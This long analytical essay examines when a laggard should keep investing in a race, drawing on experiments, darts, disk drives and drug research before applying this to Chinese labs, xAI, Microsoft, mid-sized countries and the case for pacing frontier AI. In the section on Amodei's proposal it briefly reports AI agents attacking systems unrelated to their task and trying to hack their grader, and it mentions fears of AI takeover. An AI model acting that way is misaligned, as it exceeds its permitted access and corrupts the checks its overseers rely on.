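About one player in ten spent more than the 20-dirham prize in total, and so would have lost money even by winning. This can be rational. Suppose both players spend 5 in the first stage. These amounts cancel out and the prize is still worth 20, so each player can reasonably spend up to 20 more. In equilibrium, each player's total would then exceed 20 a quarter of the time. When players could see each other's first-stage spending, totals exceeded the prize more often as the cancelled amount grew, and the rate of increase roughly matched the theoretical prediction.

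The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing because of money already spent, even though that money no longer affects the prospects. Suppose a laggard has spent 30 and must spend another 20 for a one-in-ten chance at a prize of 100. It should stop, because the next 20 has an expected return of only 10. If it continues so that the 30 won't have been wasted, it will lose another 10 on average.

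Goel and colleagues looked for this mistake in spending that the rival had matched, which gives neither side an advantage and should have no effect on the second stage. Each matched dirham was associated with 0.52 dirhams of extra second-stage spending among laggards, compared with 0.06 among leaders. Five matched dirhams also lowered a laggard's chance of stopping by about 17 percentage points. In a larger sample that included games with less information, the difference in extra spending was smaller, with 0.31 dirhams for laggards and 0.15 for leaders.

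These figures suggest that laggards are more prone to the fallacy, but there is another explanation. A laggard's matched spending is everything it spent in the first stage, while a leader's is the amount its rival spent. A student who likes to spend heavily will tend to do so in both stages, so laggards could appear to chase their losses even if none of them did. Goel and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the first-stage amounts are assigned rather than chosen by the students, which would help separate the two explanations.

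If laggards do escalate, a small lead is less likely to drive them out than the preemption models predict. A leader that expected its rival to quit could end up in an expensive contest where both sides lose money.

### Leaders who don't ease off

The same experiment shows a larger error in the model's predictions about leaders. In equilibrium, a leader with a big head start should often spend nothing more. The table compares that prediction with the average behaviour implied by Goel and colleagues' regressions for games in which the laggard had spent nothing in the first stage. All amounts are in dirhams.

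| Leader's head start | Laggard's predicted spending | Laggard's estimated spending | Leader's predicted spending | Leader's estimated spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

Laggards behaved roughly as the model predicts, reducing their effort once the head start was large enough. With a head start of 10, about 48% of them stopped, close to the predicted 50%. But only about 15% of leaders stopped, when the model predicted that half would. Students varied so much that these averages are imprecise, especially for the largest leads.

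Staying in the race from behind costs more when the leader keeps spending. A laggard 10 dirhams behind should break even on average by competing if the leader behaves as predicted. If the leader rests only 15% of the time and otherwise spends as predicted, the laggard loses an average of 3.5 dirhams each time it competes. Whether a laggard should stay in therefore depends on how the leader actually behaves as well as on the leader's best strategy.

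Professional darts players don't seem to ease off either. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) studied 4,776 matches between 2010 and 2020. Darts suits the question because opponents can't interfere with each other's throws and the draw pairs players of different ability partly at random. The favourite's average score for three darts was normally about 5 points higher than the underdog's. When the ability gap was one standard deviation wider, the underdog scored about 0.75 points less than expected and the favourite about 0.3 points more.

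The underdog's decline fits the discouragement effect. The favourite's improvement contradicts the usual theory that a stronger player relaxes against a weak opponent. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may play worse in close matches because of pressure, or may be anxious to avoid the regret of losing to a much weaker opponent.

Brox and Goller also studied the small head start a player gets from throwing first. That player never has fewer turns than the opponent, and players compete for this right by throwing one dart at the centre of the board. Comparing players of similar ability, they found that throwing first raised the underdog's average by about 0.7 points and lowered the favourite's chance of winning by about 7.5 percentage points. The favourite's score didn't change significantly. The benefit to the underdog's score appeared larger when the players were further apart in ability,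 though the estimates overlap.

Brox and Goller cite an auction experiment with a less encouraging result. Helping the weaker bidder reduced that bidder's discouragement, but the stronger bidder then became less aggressive, which offset the overall benefit. The difference may arise because bidders save money by holding back, while darts players save almost nothing by throwing badly. The darts results therefore show that a wide gap can hurt a laggard's performance, but not how much a laggard should spend. They also can't show the effects of recklessness that endangers other competitors' prizes, because darts has no such risk.

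### Patent races in the laboratory

Zizzo (2002) tested a longer contest than the auction or the darts matches, the multi-stage patent race modeled by Harris and Vickers. The model predicts that the leader outspends the laggard and that the race comes close to a monopoly as the gap widens. In the experiment, leaders didn't invest more than laggards unless the laggards were far behind, and the race didn't approach a monopoly. Tied players invested more near the end, as predicted, but this is weak support because players in general invested more as they progressed.

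Kassab and Xie's experiment came closer to the theory because leaders invested more than laggards. Tied players invested the most, and players who started behind were less likely to win. Players also invested more after a round in which they benefited from knowledge that spilled over from their rival. Access to the leader's discoveries can therefore encourage a laggard to do more research of its own instead of just copying, which matters when it is deciding whether to stay in the race.

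The two experiments differ on whether a laggard that is slightly behind invests less than the leader, but neither supports the preemption models' strongest prediction, that the smallest lead should drive everyone else out. Zizzo's moderate laggards kept investing at about the leader's rate, while laggards in Kassab and Xie's races invested less but had not all quit. People do therefore make partial investments when they are behind, although that doesn't prove it was profitable for them.

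### Disk drives and drugs

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk-drive firms behind the technological leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern remained after he allowed for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. It was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and in periods with many entrants. Rivalry between particular firms should matter less in both situations, so this is some evidence that the laggards were responding to the leader.

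The result seems to support Doraszelski's model, in which a leader can relax because its past research may still produce a discovery, but a leader may also hold back because a new product would take sales from its old one, which economists call cannibalisation. Igami (2013) studied this effect using records of disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms innovated later than newcomers, even though they had lower costs and a strong motive to innovate first to keep newcomers out. Igami estimated that cannibalisation explained at least 51% of the delay.

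Cannibalisation matters less when the prize is bigger. Suppose the leader's old product earns 40 and a new one that replaces it would earn 100. The leader gains only 60 by innovating, while a laggard with no product to lose gains 100. If the new product would earn 1,000, the gains are 960 and 1,000, so the laggard gains only about 4% more than the leader. A forum post, *is ai like disk drives*, asks whether the payoffs from innovation might also lead laggards to innovate more in AI. If the prize is as large as people who favour racing expect, cannibalisation gives little reason to think laggards would.

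*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997 and finds that leadership lasted longer in some parts of the industry than in others, with leaders of mature product generations tending to stay ahead. Small firms sold their innovations themselves when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one, but licensed them to others in mature generations. A firm that trailed in a mature technology could therefore earn something from research without winning the market, an option missing from most of the laboratory games.

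The laggards in Lerner's disk-drive study behaved very differently from those in Kassab and Xie's experiment, who invested less than leaders. One reason is that laboratory players usually compete for the same prize, whereas an established firm has an old product to protect. The studies also measured different things, since Lerner looked at whether firms innovated and Kassab and Xie looked at how much players invested. A real laggard can sometimes improve its product cheaply by learning from the leader's, so it may innovate more while spending less. Lerner's result therefore doesn't prove that laggards try harder.

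Drug discovery is closer to a winner-takes-all race, because a patent can exclude every firm but the first. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, used internal data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies to check whether such competition leads firms to race. They found little sign that it does. Firms' investments were only weakly related to their rivals' once the analysis allowed for events that affected all of them, and differences in the firms' own capabilities explained more of the variation in investment.

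The drug companies' records show how easy it is to misjudge any race from spending alone. When a scientific discovery makes a field more promising, every firm has a reason to spend more on it, even if it ignores the others. An observer who saw only the rising budgets might conclude that the firms were responding to their rivals, and wrongly predict that if one slowed down, the rest would too.

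## Deciding how much to invest from behind in AI

A laggard in AI can have good reasons to spend money on a race it expects to lose. It may want to use and sell AI that is nearly as good as the best, to keep the ability to expand its effort later, or to own something that gives it a say when others write the rules. These aims require very different budgets from an attempt to win, so a laggard has to know its aim before it can decide how much to spend.

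### The tests in order

A laggard can quit, keep a small stake, fund a follower's budget, or go all in. A small stake pays for experiments and for the staff and equipment needed to use other people's advances. A follower's budget is enough to stay at a roughly constant distance behind the leader. A laggard can choose among the four options by asking these questions in order.

1. What is the money for? The laggard should put a separate value on winning and on everything it would get without winning, because the remaining tests affect them differently.
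2. How much does extra effort raise the chance of winning? Gradual returns favour partial investment. If the bigger spender nearly always wins, a much weaker laggard should give up on winning.
3. Can the gap close? A laggard with its own method, or with a new stage of the technology ahead of it, has a reason to spend more than a follower would. One that can only copy the leader doesn't.
4. Is there a threshold? If the laggard can't reach it, it should quit or find partners. If it can, it should spend enough to pass, which means going all in only if that takes the whole budget. If nobody knows where the threshold is and a test is cheap, a small stake comes first.
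5. What is second place worth? A follower's budget makes sense if followers keep much of the benefit, and a small stake if anyone can get that benefit without racing. If second place is worthless, the laggard must either make a serious attempt to win or quit.
6. How much danger does the laggard's own speed add? The answer mainly determines how to divide the budget between speed and safety. It is also a reason to follow or quit if the laggard would add a lot of danger for a small chance of winning.
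7. How would rivals respond? If the leader would slow down when the laggard does, a smaller budget costs less ground. If the leader would bargain only with a laggard that could start racing again, the ability to do so is worth paying for.

Going all in is rational only if the prize is large, the last unit of effort is still worth making, and second place is much worse than first. If a laggard can't reach the threshold for winning, that alone rules out trying to win, but the laggard may still gain by following.

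### Chinese frontier laboratories

Chinese laboratories are not far behind American ones in time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones on its capabilities index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Those data run only to about early 2026. The writer Dan Wang gave a similar figure of six to nine months that November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

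The lag varies between skills. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

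Two months later, another Chinese model did much better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete attacks about as well as a particular American model. Five months earlier, that American model's developer had judged it too dangerous to release. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, though five months is not very different from six. The larger change is that anyone can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards.

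The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in capability. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the largest AI data centres in China has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow by about three quarters by early 2028.

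Comparing two sites exaggerates the national gap, because Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad and obtain them illegally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, nearly nine times the power now in use at Horinger. Wang puts the American advantage nationally at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. The gap in chip production is larger still, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

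### Efficiency and distillation

Kyle Chan told the House select committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency and low running costs, partly because they are short of chips and capital. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes this focus to Beijing's policy priorities. A laboratory that mainly wants its models to be cheap and widely used is investing to share in the benefits of AI, whether or not it also hopes to win the race.

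Chinese laboratories also save money through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch.

The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation, and accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the answers. This claim is imprecise, and it comes from committees that want Congress to act against these companies. A delay at Z.AI provides more direct evidence. The company planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*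 (2026).

Distillation strengthens the case for following much more than the case for trying to win. It lowers the cost of reaching a level the leader has already reached, but does little to help the laggard go beyond it. It also leaves the laggard dependent on the leader, who can widen the gap by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping the best models private.

### What tighter chip rules change

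Since November 19, 2026, the United States has tried to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres by requiring licences. The Business Times' sources expect the time between Moonshot's major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

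Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how the national gap in computing power would change under two policies. Under looser rules, Chinese companies would rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under strict rules, the United States would enforce its limits on rental, smuggling and exports. The last two columns of the table apply a Tullock contest with r = 1 to these gaps, assuming each gap reflects how much more the laggard pays for the same effort.

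| Gap in computing power | Scenario | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's expected gain after costs, as a share of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 1 | 2030, looser rules, strong growth in Chinese chip production | 25% | 6.3% |
| 5 to 1 | 2030, looser rules with weak growth, or strict rules with strong growth | 17% | 2.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 2027, without strict enforcement | 14% | 2.0% |
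| 12 to 1 | 2027, strict rules | 8% | 0.6% |
| 17 to 1 | 2030, strict rules, weak growth in Chinese chip production | 6% | 0.3% |

Doubling the gap from six to one to twelve to one roughly halves the laggard's chance of winning but cuts its expected gain by more than two thirds. If the prize were $100 billion and the laggard had to pay a fixed cost of $1 billion to compete, it would still make about $1 billion on average at six to one. At twelve to one, it would lose about $400 million on average and should stop trying to win.

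Under Sahm's formula for unequal competitors, a laggard facing a sixfold gap should stop investing steadily once r passes 1.13, or 1.07 if the gap is twelvefold. So if AI is even slightly more decisive than a raffle, trying to win doesn't justify steady investment. The calculation treats each country as one competitor and computing power as the only kind of effort. Chinese laboratories' efficiency makes their real disadvantage smaller, but a single laboratory has access to only part of its country's chips.

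The case for following is much stronger. A model that is nine months behind instead of seven is still useful, and the House committees found that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough. A Chinese laboratory in late 2026 is therefore best off budgeting to follow. Z.AI seems to have adjusted this way. While its model of about 3 trillion parameters was delayed, the company released one with 750 billion that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

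Researchers have measured one input to this verdict, the lag, and estimated another, the computing power, with wide margins of error. They are still guessing how decisive computing power is and how much a follower will earn. State funds and subsidised computing help to cover the laboratories' losses, so their current prices don't show what a follower would earn without support.

Investing from behind would no longer be worthwhile for most of these laboratories if a competitive American open-weight model were available at a similar price, because they would lose their customers even if they fell no further behind. The House committees recommend building such a model. The Chinese government might still pay for a follower to avoid depending on American companies. It would have reason to spend far more if it came to believe that self-improving AI would give the leader a decisive advantage. Rhodium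 Group regards whether self-improving AI would do so as the central question in the debate over controls.

### xAI and Microsoft

Two American companies behind the frontier have approached the AI race differently. Elon Musk wants his AI company, xAI, to overtake its rivals, and in December 2025 he reportedly told staff that it would do so if it survived the next two to three years. In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, described a strategy of playing "a very tight second". He said that waiting three to six months for others to reach the frontier made it cheaper to build a model for a specific purpose.

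xAI, now part of SpaceX, has invested on the scale its aim requires. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of Horinger, which makes it the largest AI data centre in the world. On the same index that shows Chinese models seven months behind on average, xAI's models have been between one month and almost a year behind the frontier. It came closest in July 2025. Owning the largest site has evidently not been enough to put xAI in the lead, but that is weak evidence against the importance of computing power, since its rivals spread theirs over many sites and may have more in total.

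Now that SpaceX has built Colossus 2, the relevant cost of using its chips for xAI's models is what they could earn in another use. Suppose other developers would pay $10 billion a year for them, and overtaking the leaders would be worth $200 billion to xAI. Using the chips for its own models is worthwhile if a year of that work raises xAI's chance of overtaking by more than five percentage points. A gain that large is plausible for a company that has been within a month of the frontier, so a very large budget is defensible. If a rival offered enough, renting out the chips would be the better choice. Outsiders can measure the size of the data centre and the lag, but they can only guess whether a year of work would add five points and whether overtaking is worth $200 billion.

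Microsoft's calculation depends on how quickly a given capability gets cheaper. If the computation needed for that capability halves every eight months, as *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates, waiting three months saves 23% and waiting six saves about 40%. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $600 million in six months, so waiting is better if arriving six months late would lose Microsoft less than $400 million in profit. That loss was probably small when Suleyman spoke, because Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models in the meantime.

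However, Microsoft was only partly free to choose to follow, because its contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing AGI on its own. A new agreement in October 2025 removed that restriction, gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI, and extended its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The next month, Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence.

Second place is worth a great deal to Microsoft because it can still use OpenAI's models and profits through its shares if OpenAI wins. The new team therefore doesn't mean that following had failed. Microsoft's own research preserves the option of competing at the frontier if OpenAI falls behind or the two companies fall out. A follower's budget plus a stake in frontier research suits that position. The contract terms are known, and researchers have estimated how fast costs fall, though their estimates vary widely. But Microsoft has to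 guess how much profit it would lose by being late and whether OpenAI will stay near the front. If it lost access to OpenAI's models, it would have a strong reason to pay for a full frontier programme of its own.

### A mid-sized country

A country with a rich but not enormous economy could build its own frontier model, join a shared project, or adapt other people's models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that each next-generation training run will cost $1 billion to $10 billion, which makes the first option very expensive. A site equivalent to Horinger, which cost an estimated $6.4 billion, would give the country one fourteenth of the computing power at Colossus 2.

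Some countries have paid for their own models without trying to lead. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer. That same year, South Korea chose five teams to develop national models, with a target of 95% of the performance of the world's best, and planned to drop the weaker teams as the program went on. The Korean plan sets a follower's target and gives the government a series of options, since it can stop paying for an approach that isn't working.

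Adopting existing models gets a country most of the way to the frontier for much less money. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a difference similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The country still has to pay for computers to run the models and for people who can adapt them to its language, laws and industries. This investment is small, and without it the country would benefit much less from progress elsewhere.

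The main objection is dependence on foreign suppliers. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An American supplier could also cut a country off. A domestic model can insure against a cutoff, and the value of that insurance depends on how likely a cutoff is and how much damage it would do.

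Suppose AI services from abroad are worth $10 billion a year to a country, and a domestic programme costing $500 million a year would preserve 60% of that value in a cutoff. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of losing access for a year is above 8%. If the country runs downloaded models on its own computers, a supplier can't take them back, and a cutoff would deprive it only of later improvements. If those are worth $2 billion and the programme would again preserve 60%, the chance of a cutoff would have to be above 42% to justify the programme. Downloading models therefore cheaply provides much of the independence that a national model would.

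Ten countries that trusted each other to pay $1 billion each could together afford a training run at the top of the projected range. But if costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, each would have to pay $3.5 billion for a comparable project a year later. Shared data centres and models for a fixed purpose, such as medicine or translation, are safer projects because they remain useful after more advanced models appear. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will affect the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A country that accepts this argument can contribute sites, electricity or money to a coalition without training a frontier model.

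Such contributions may also be the best way to gain a say in the rules, because a country that supplies something frontier developers can't easily replace has more to bargain with than one whose model nobody else needs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* compares the strengths of China and a group of allied countries in each part of the AI supply chain, including makers of gas turbines, telecom equipment and older kinds of chips. It also identifies areas where a large common market may matter more than national self-sufficiency.

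The tests suggest that most mid-sized countries should quit the race for the frontier, pay for the ability to adapt other people's models, and join shared projects that don't depend on staying first. The best-measured inputs are how far open models lag behind the frontier and what hardware costs, while the chance of a cutoff and the influence a country would gain by contributing are political guesses. The conclusion would change if developers stopped publishing the weights of strong models, because countries would then have to rent AI on a supplier's terms. A shared model would be much easier to justify in that case, even if it stayed well behind the frontier.

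## Judging the claim that safety limits forfeit the AI race

The companies and politicians who argued about AI in the second half of 2026 mostly took huge budgets for granted and disagreed about how fast to develop it. The strongest case against slowing down for safety is that rivals won't slow down, and that AI has started to build better AI, so a small lead now will soon be a very large one. A competitor that spends even a few months on safety could therefore lose its lead for good.

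METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 2026). METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

### What has to be true for safety to cost the race

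One premise is that rivals will keep racing whatever anyone else does. If a rival would quickly notice a slowdown, Fudenberg and Koh's results justify racing forever only for someone who is about 70% sure that the rival would never stop.

The claim also assumes that a short lead becomes permanent. In Gan's model of a takeoff, a competitor three months behind finishes three months after the leader, unless the leader uses those months to block it. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that AI had not yet reached the point where its acceleration would sustain itself, though they didn't rule out that it could soon.

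Dropping safety altogether makes sense only if defeat is much worse than disaster. In the earlier example of a laggard dividing its budget between speed and safety, the laggard still did best to spend a third on safety when it considered defeat and disaster equally bad.

The remaining premise is that the lead is too small to give up any of it for safety. Suppose a leader expects to finish seven months ahead, which is the average lead Epoch AI found for American models over Chinese ones, and its forecast follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months. Suppose also that a rushed technology is safe 60% of the time, and that losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

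| Months spent on safety | Chance of still finishing first | Chance of a safe technology needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 62% |
| 4 | 84% | 71% |
| 6 | 63% | 94% |

The first two months of delay barely reduce the leader's chance of finishing first, because it would probably have won by more than that. If the competitors were level, a two-month delay would cut that chance from 50% to 25%, and even making the technology perfectly safe wouldn't make up for the loss. So the claim that no delay is worthwhile is much more plausible for two closely matched companies than for the United States and China.

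### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

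He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
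3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which slows nobody down but makes later promises easier to check. The September essay was therefore not an offer to slow down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pace frontier AI development more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following the proposed rules voluntarily. He still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

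### Why a lead in computing power might pay for pacing

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks whether the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead over China. Under pacing, a company might cap the computing power it uses for research while continuing to sell and use AI. Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is its multiyear lead in computing power, not its lead of a few months in research. He puts the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at nine to one, close to the ten to one in Scott Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

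A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because researchers can't divide all their work into parts that run at the same time. That speedup is very close to the square root of the computing ratio (√3.5 is 1.87), and Gan's model also uses a square root. The American laboratory could therefore cut its research computing to 29% of the present amount and still progress as fast as the Chinese one. At 57%, it would have twice the Chinese laboratory's research computing and, by that rule, progress 1.4 times as fast.

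Parrack adds that even if research speeds were equal, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, it would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. If four American laboratories each matched China's research computing separately, the figure would be 14.

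*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a company might do this. The example company uses 64% of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under pacing, capability research falls to 19%, serving customers rises to 51%, and research on safety and other matters rises from 4% to 11%. Independent auditors check the figures. By the square-root rule, the company would move at 54% of its former speed, almost exactly the speed of Parrack's Chinese laboratory.

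Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway AI self-improvement) by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Amodei expects much more from the same time. Nobody has measured how much a year of pacing would improve safety.

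### How much of China's speed comes from America

If American laboratories work 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have been growing, yet Chinese models have stayed an average of seven months behind since 2023. Copying would explain why the gap hasn't widened. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. They argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think pacing in America alone would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing.

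As a rough calculation, suppose a Chinese laboratory would move at 1/1.9, or 53%, of American speed by itself but has kept up by copying. Copying then supplies the other 47% of its speed. Now suppose American laboratories start seven months ahead and slow to 53% of full speed for a year.

| What happens to copying | Chinese laboratory's speed, compared with full American speed | American lead after a year |
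| --- | --- | --- |
| It continues as before | 100% | 1.3 months |
| It slows in proportion to American progress | 78% | 4 months |
| It stops | 53% | 7 months |

The top row may be the best guide to the early months, since a competitor seven months behind still has existing American work to copy. The split between copying and independent work also assumes that today's ratio of 3.5 has held since 2023, which it may not have. But on any plausible numbers, Parrack's result that an American laboratory can cut its research computing by 71% without losing ground holds only if copying nearly stops.

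Racing doesn't protect the lead from theft either. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. If a startup can do that, a government could probably steal an automated AI researcher soon after a laboratory built one. One of Parrack's arguments for pacing is that it would give laboratories time to improve their security.

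### Three ways the computing advantage could fail

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies can't. If the United States has nine times China's computing power, an American laboratory needs more than a ninth of the American total to exceed all of China's. A laboratory with a twentieth would have less than half as much as a Chinese national project. American companies could pool their own chips in reply, but Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

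Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. In Rhodium Group's least favourable scenario for the United States, the national gap falls to three to one by 2030. If the gap between individual laboratories shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2, the American speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.1, leaving almost no room to slow down for safety. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* cites Alexander's estimate that export policy could put the American advantage anywhere from 1.7-fold to 30-fold. For anyone who wants pacing, chip controls therefore matter more than the exact size of today's lead.

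The United States might also lose its lead by accident. The gap with China has been as small as four months, and if copying continued at its old rate, American laboratories working at 53% speed would lose a four-month lead in a little over eight months. A company that has only moved its chips from research to customers can move them back. But it might notice the shrinking lead too late, which is a reason to test new Chinese models promptly and to start with a mild slowdown.

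### Objections from Washington and Beijing

House Speaker Mike Johnson was arguing against a moratorium when he warned about losing the edge to China, and he has a point about that policy. With American research stopped, the Chinese laboratory in the example would close a seven-month gap in seven months if it could keep copying, and in about 13 months if it couldn't.

His position on pacing is harder to defend. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes him as saying of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026) reports that two days earlier he had told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development. But a voluntary slowdown gives up as much of the lead as a compulsory one of the same size, and it improves safety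 less if only some companies take part. In Gan's model, one laboratory acting alone achieved about a quarter of what a common rule did.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump justified refusing to slow AI development by saying "we're leading China by a lot". But a country with a large lead could slow down moderately and still stay ahead. That same week, Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

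Chinese critics such as the analyst Ma Jihua don't expect much restraint. Amodei's plan also gives Beijing grounds for suspicion, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its chip controls. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States defends its lead in computing power.

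Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. Whether China should refuse permanent second place depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose first place is worth 100, disaster is worth 0, and China has a 10% chance of winning if disaster is avoided. If a deal would cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 20%, China gains by accepting permanent second place if that is worth more than 23. If the deal would only cut the chance from 10% to 5%, second place has to be worth more than 64.

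The United States could therefore make a deal more attractive by convincing China of the danger or by improving the outcome for the country that comes second. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. But the United States doesn't have to wait for a deal to pace its own development, since Parrack's argument assumes that China keeps going.

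The claim that safety limits forfeit the race is therefore wrong about moderate American pacing in late 2026. The United States could probably run its leading laboratories at about half speed for a year and still be ahead, though perhaps by only a month or so if it did nothing about copying. The claim would be right if the computing gap fell to around three to one, or if China could copy freely and pacing had to last well over a year. It would also be right if a lead of a few weeks could bring permanent domination and nobody could measure the gap that precisely. If the extra time did not improve safety, pacing would reduce the American lead without any benefit.

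### One laboratory under its own limits

A single company has less room for safety limits, because its nearest rivals may be only weeks behind. Amodei calls his strategy for Anthropic a race to the top. The company tries to show that careful practices are possible and lets competition for staff and customers push others to adopt them. He says this doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

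Amodei admits that setting norms works better from first place and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade-off. He argues that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to superintelligence itself, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set norms from second place.

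The safety case for leading therefore depends on how much extra influence first place brings. Suppose Anthropic's example lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points if it leads and by three if it runs second. On safety grounds, it should lead only if the extra acceleration from leading raises that chance by less than two points. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, and Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in believing that leading is right.

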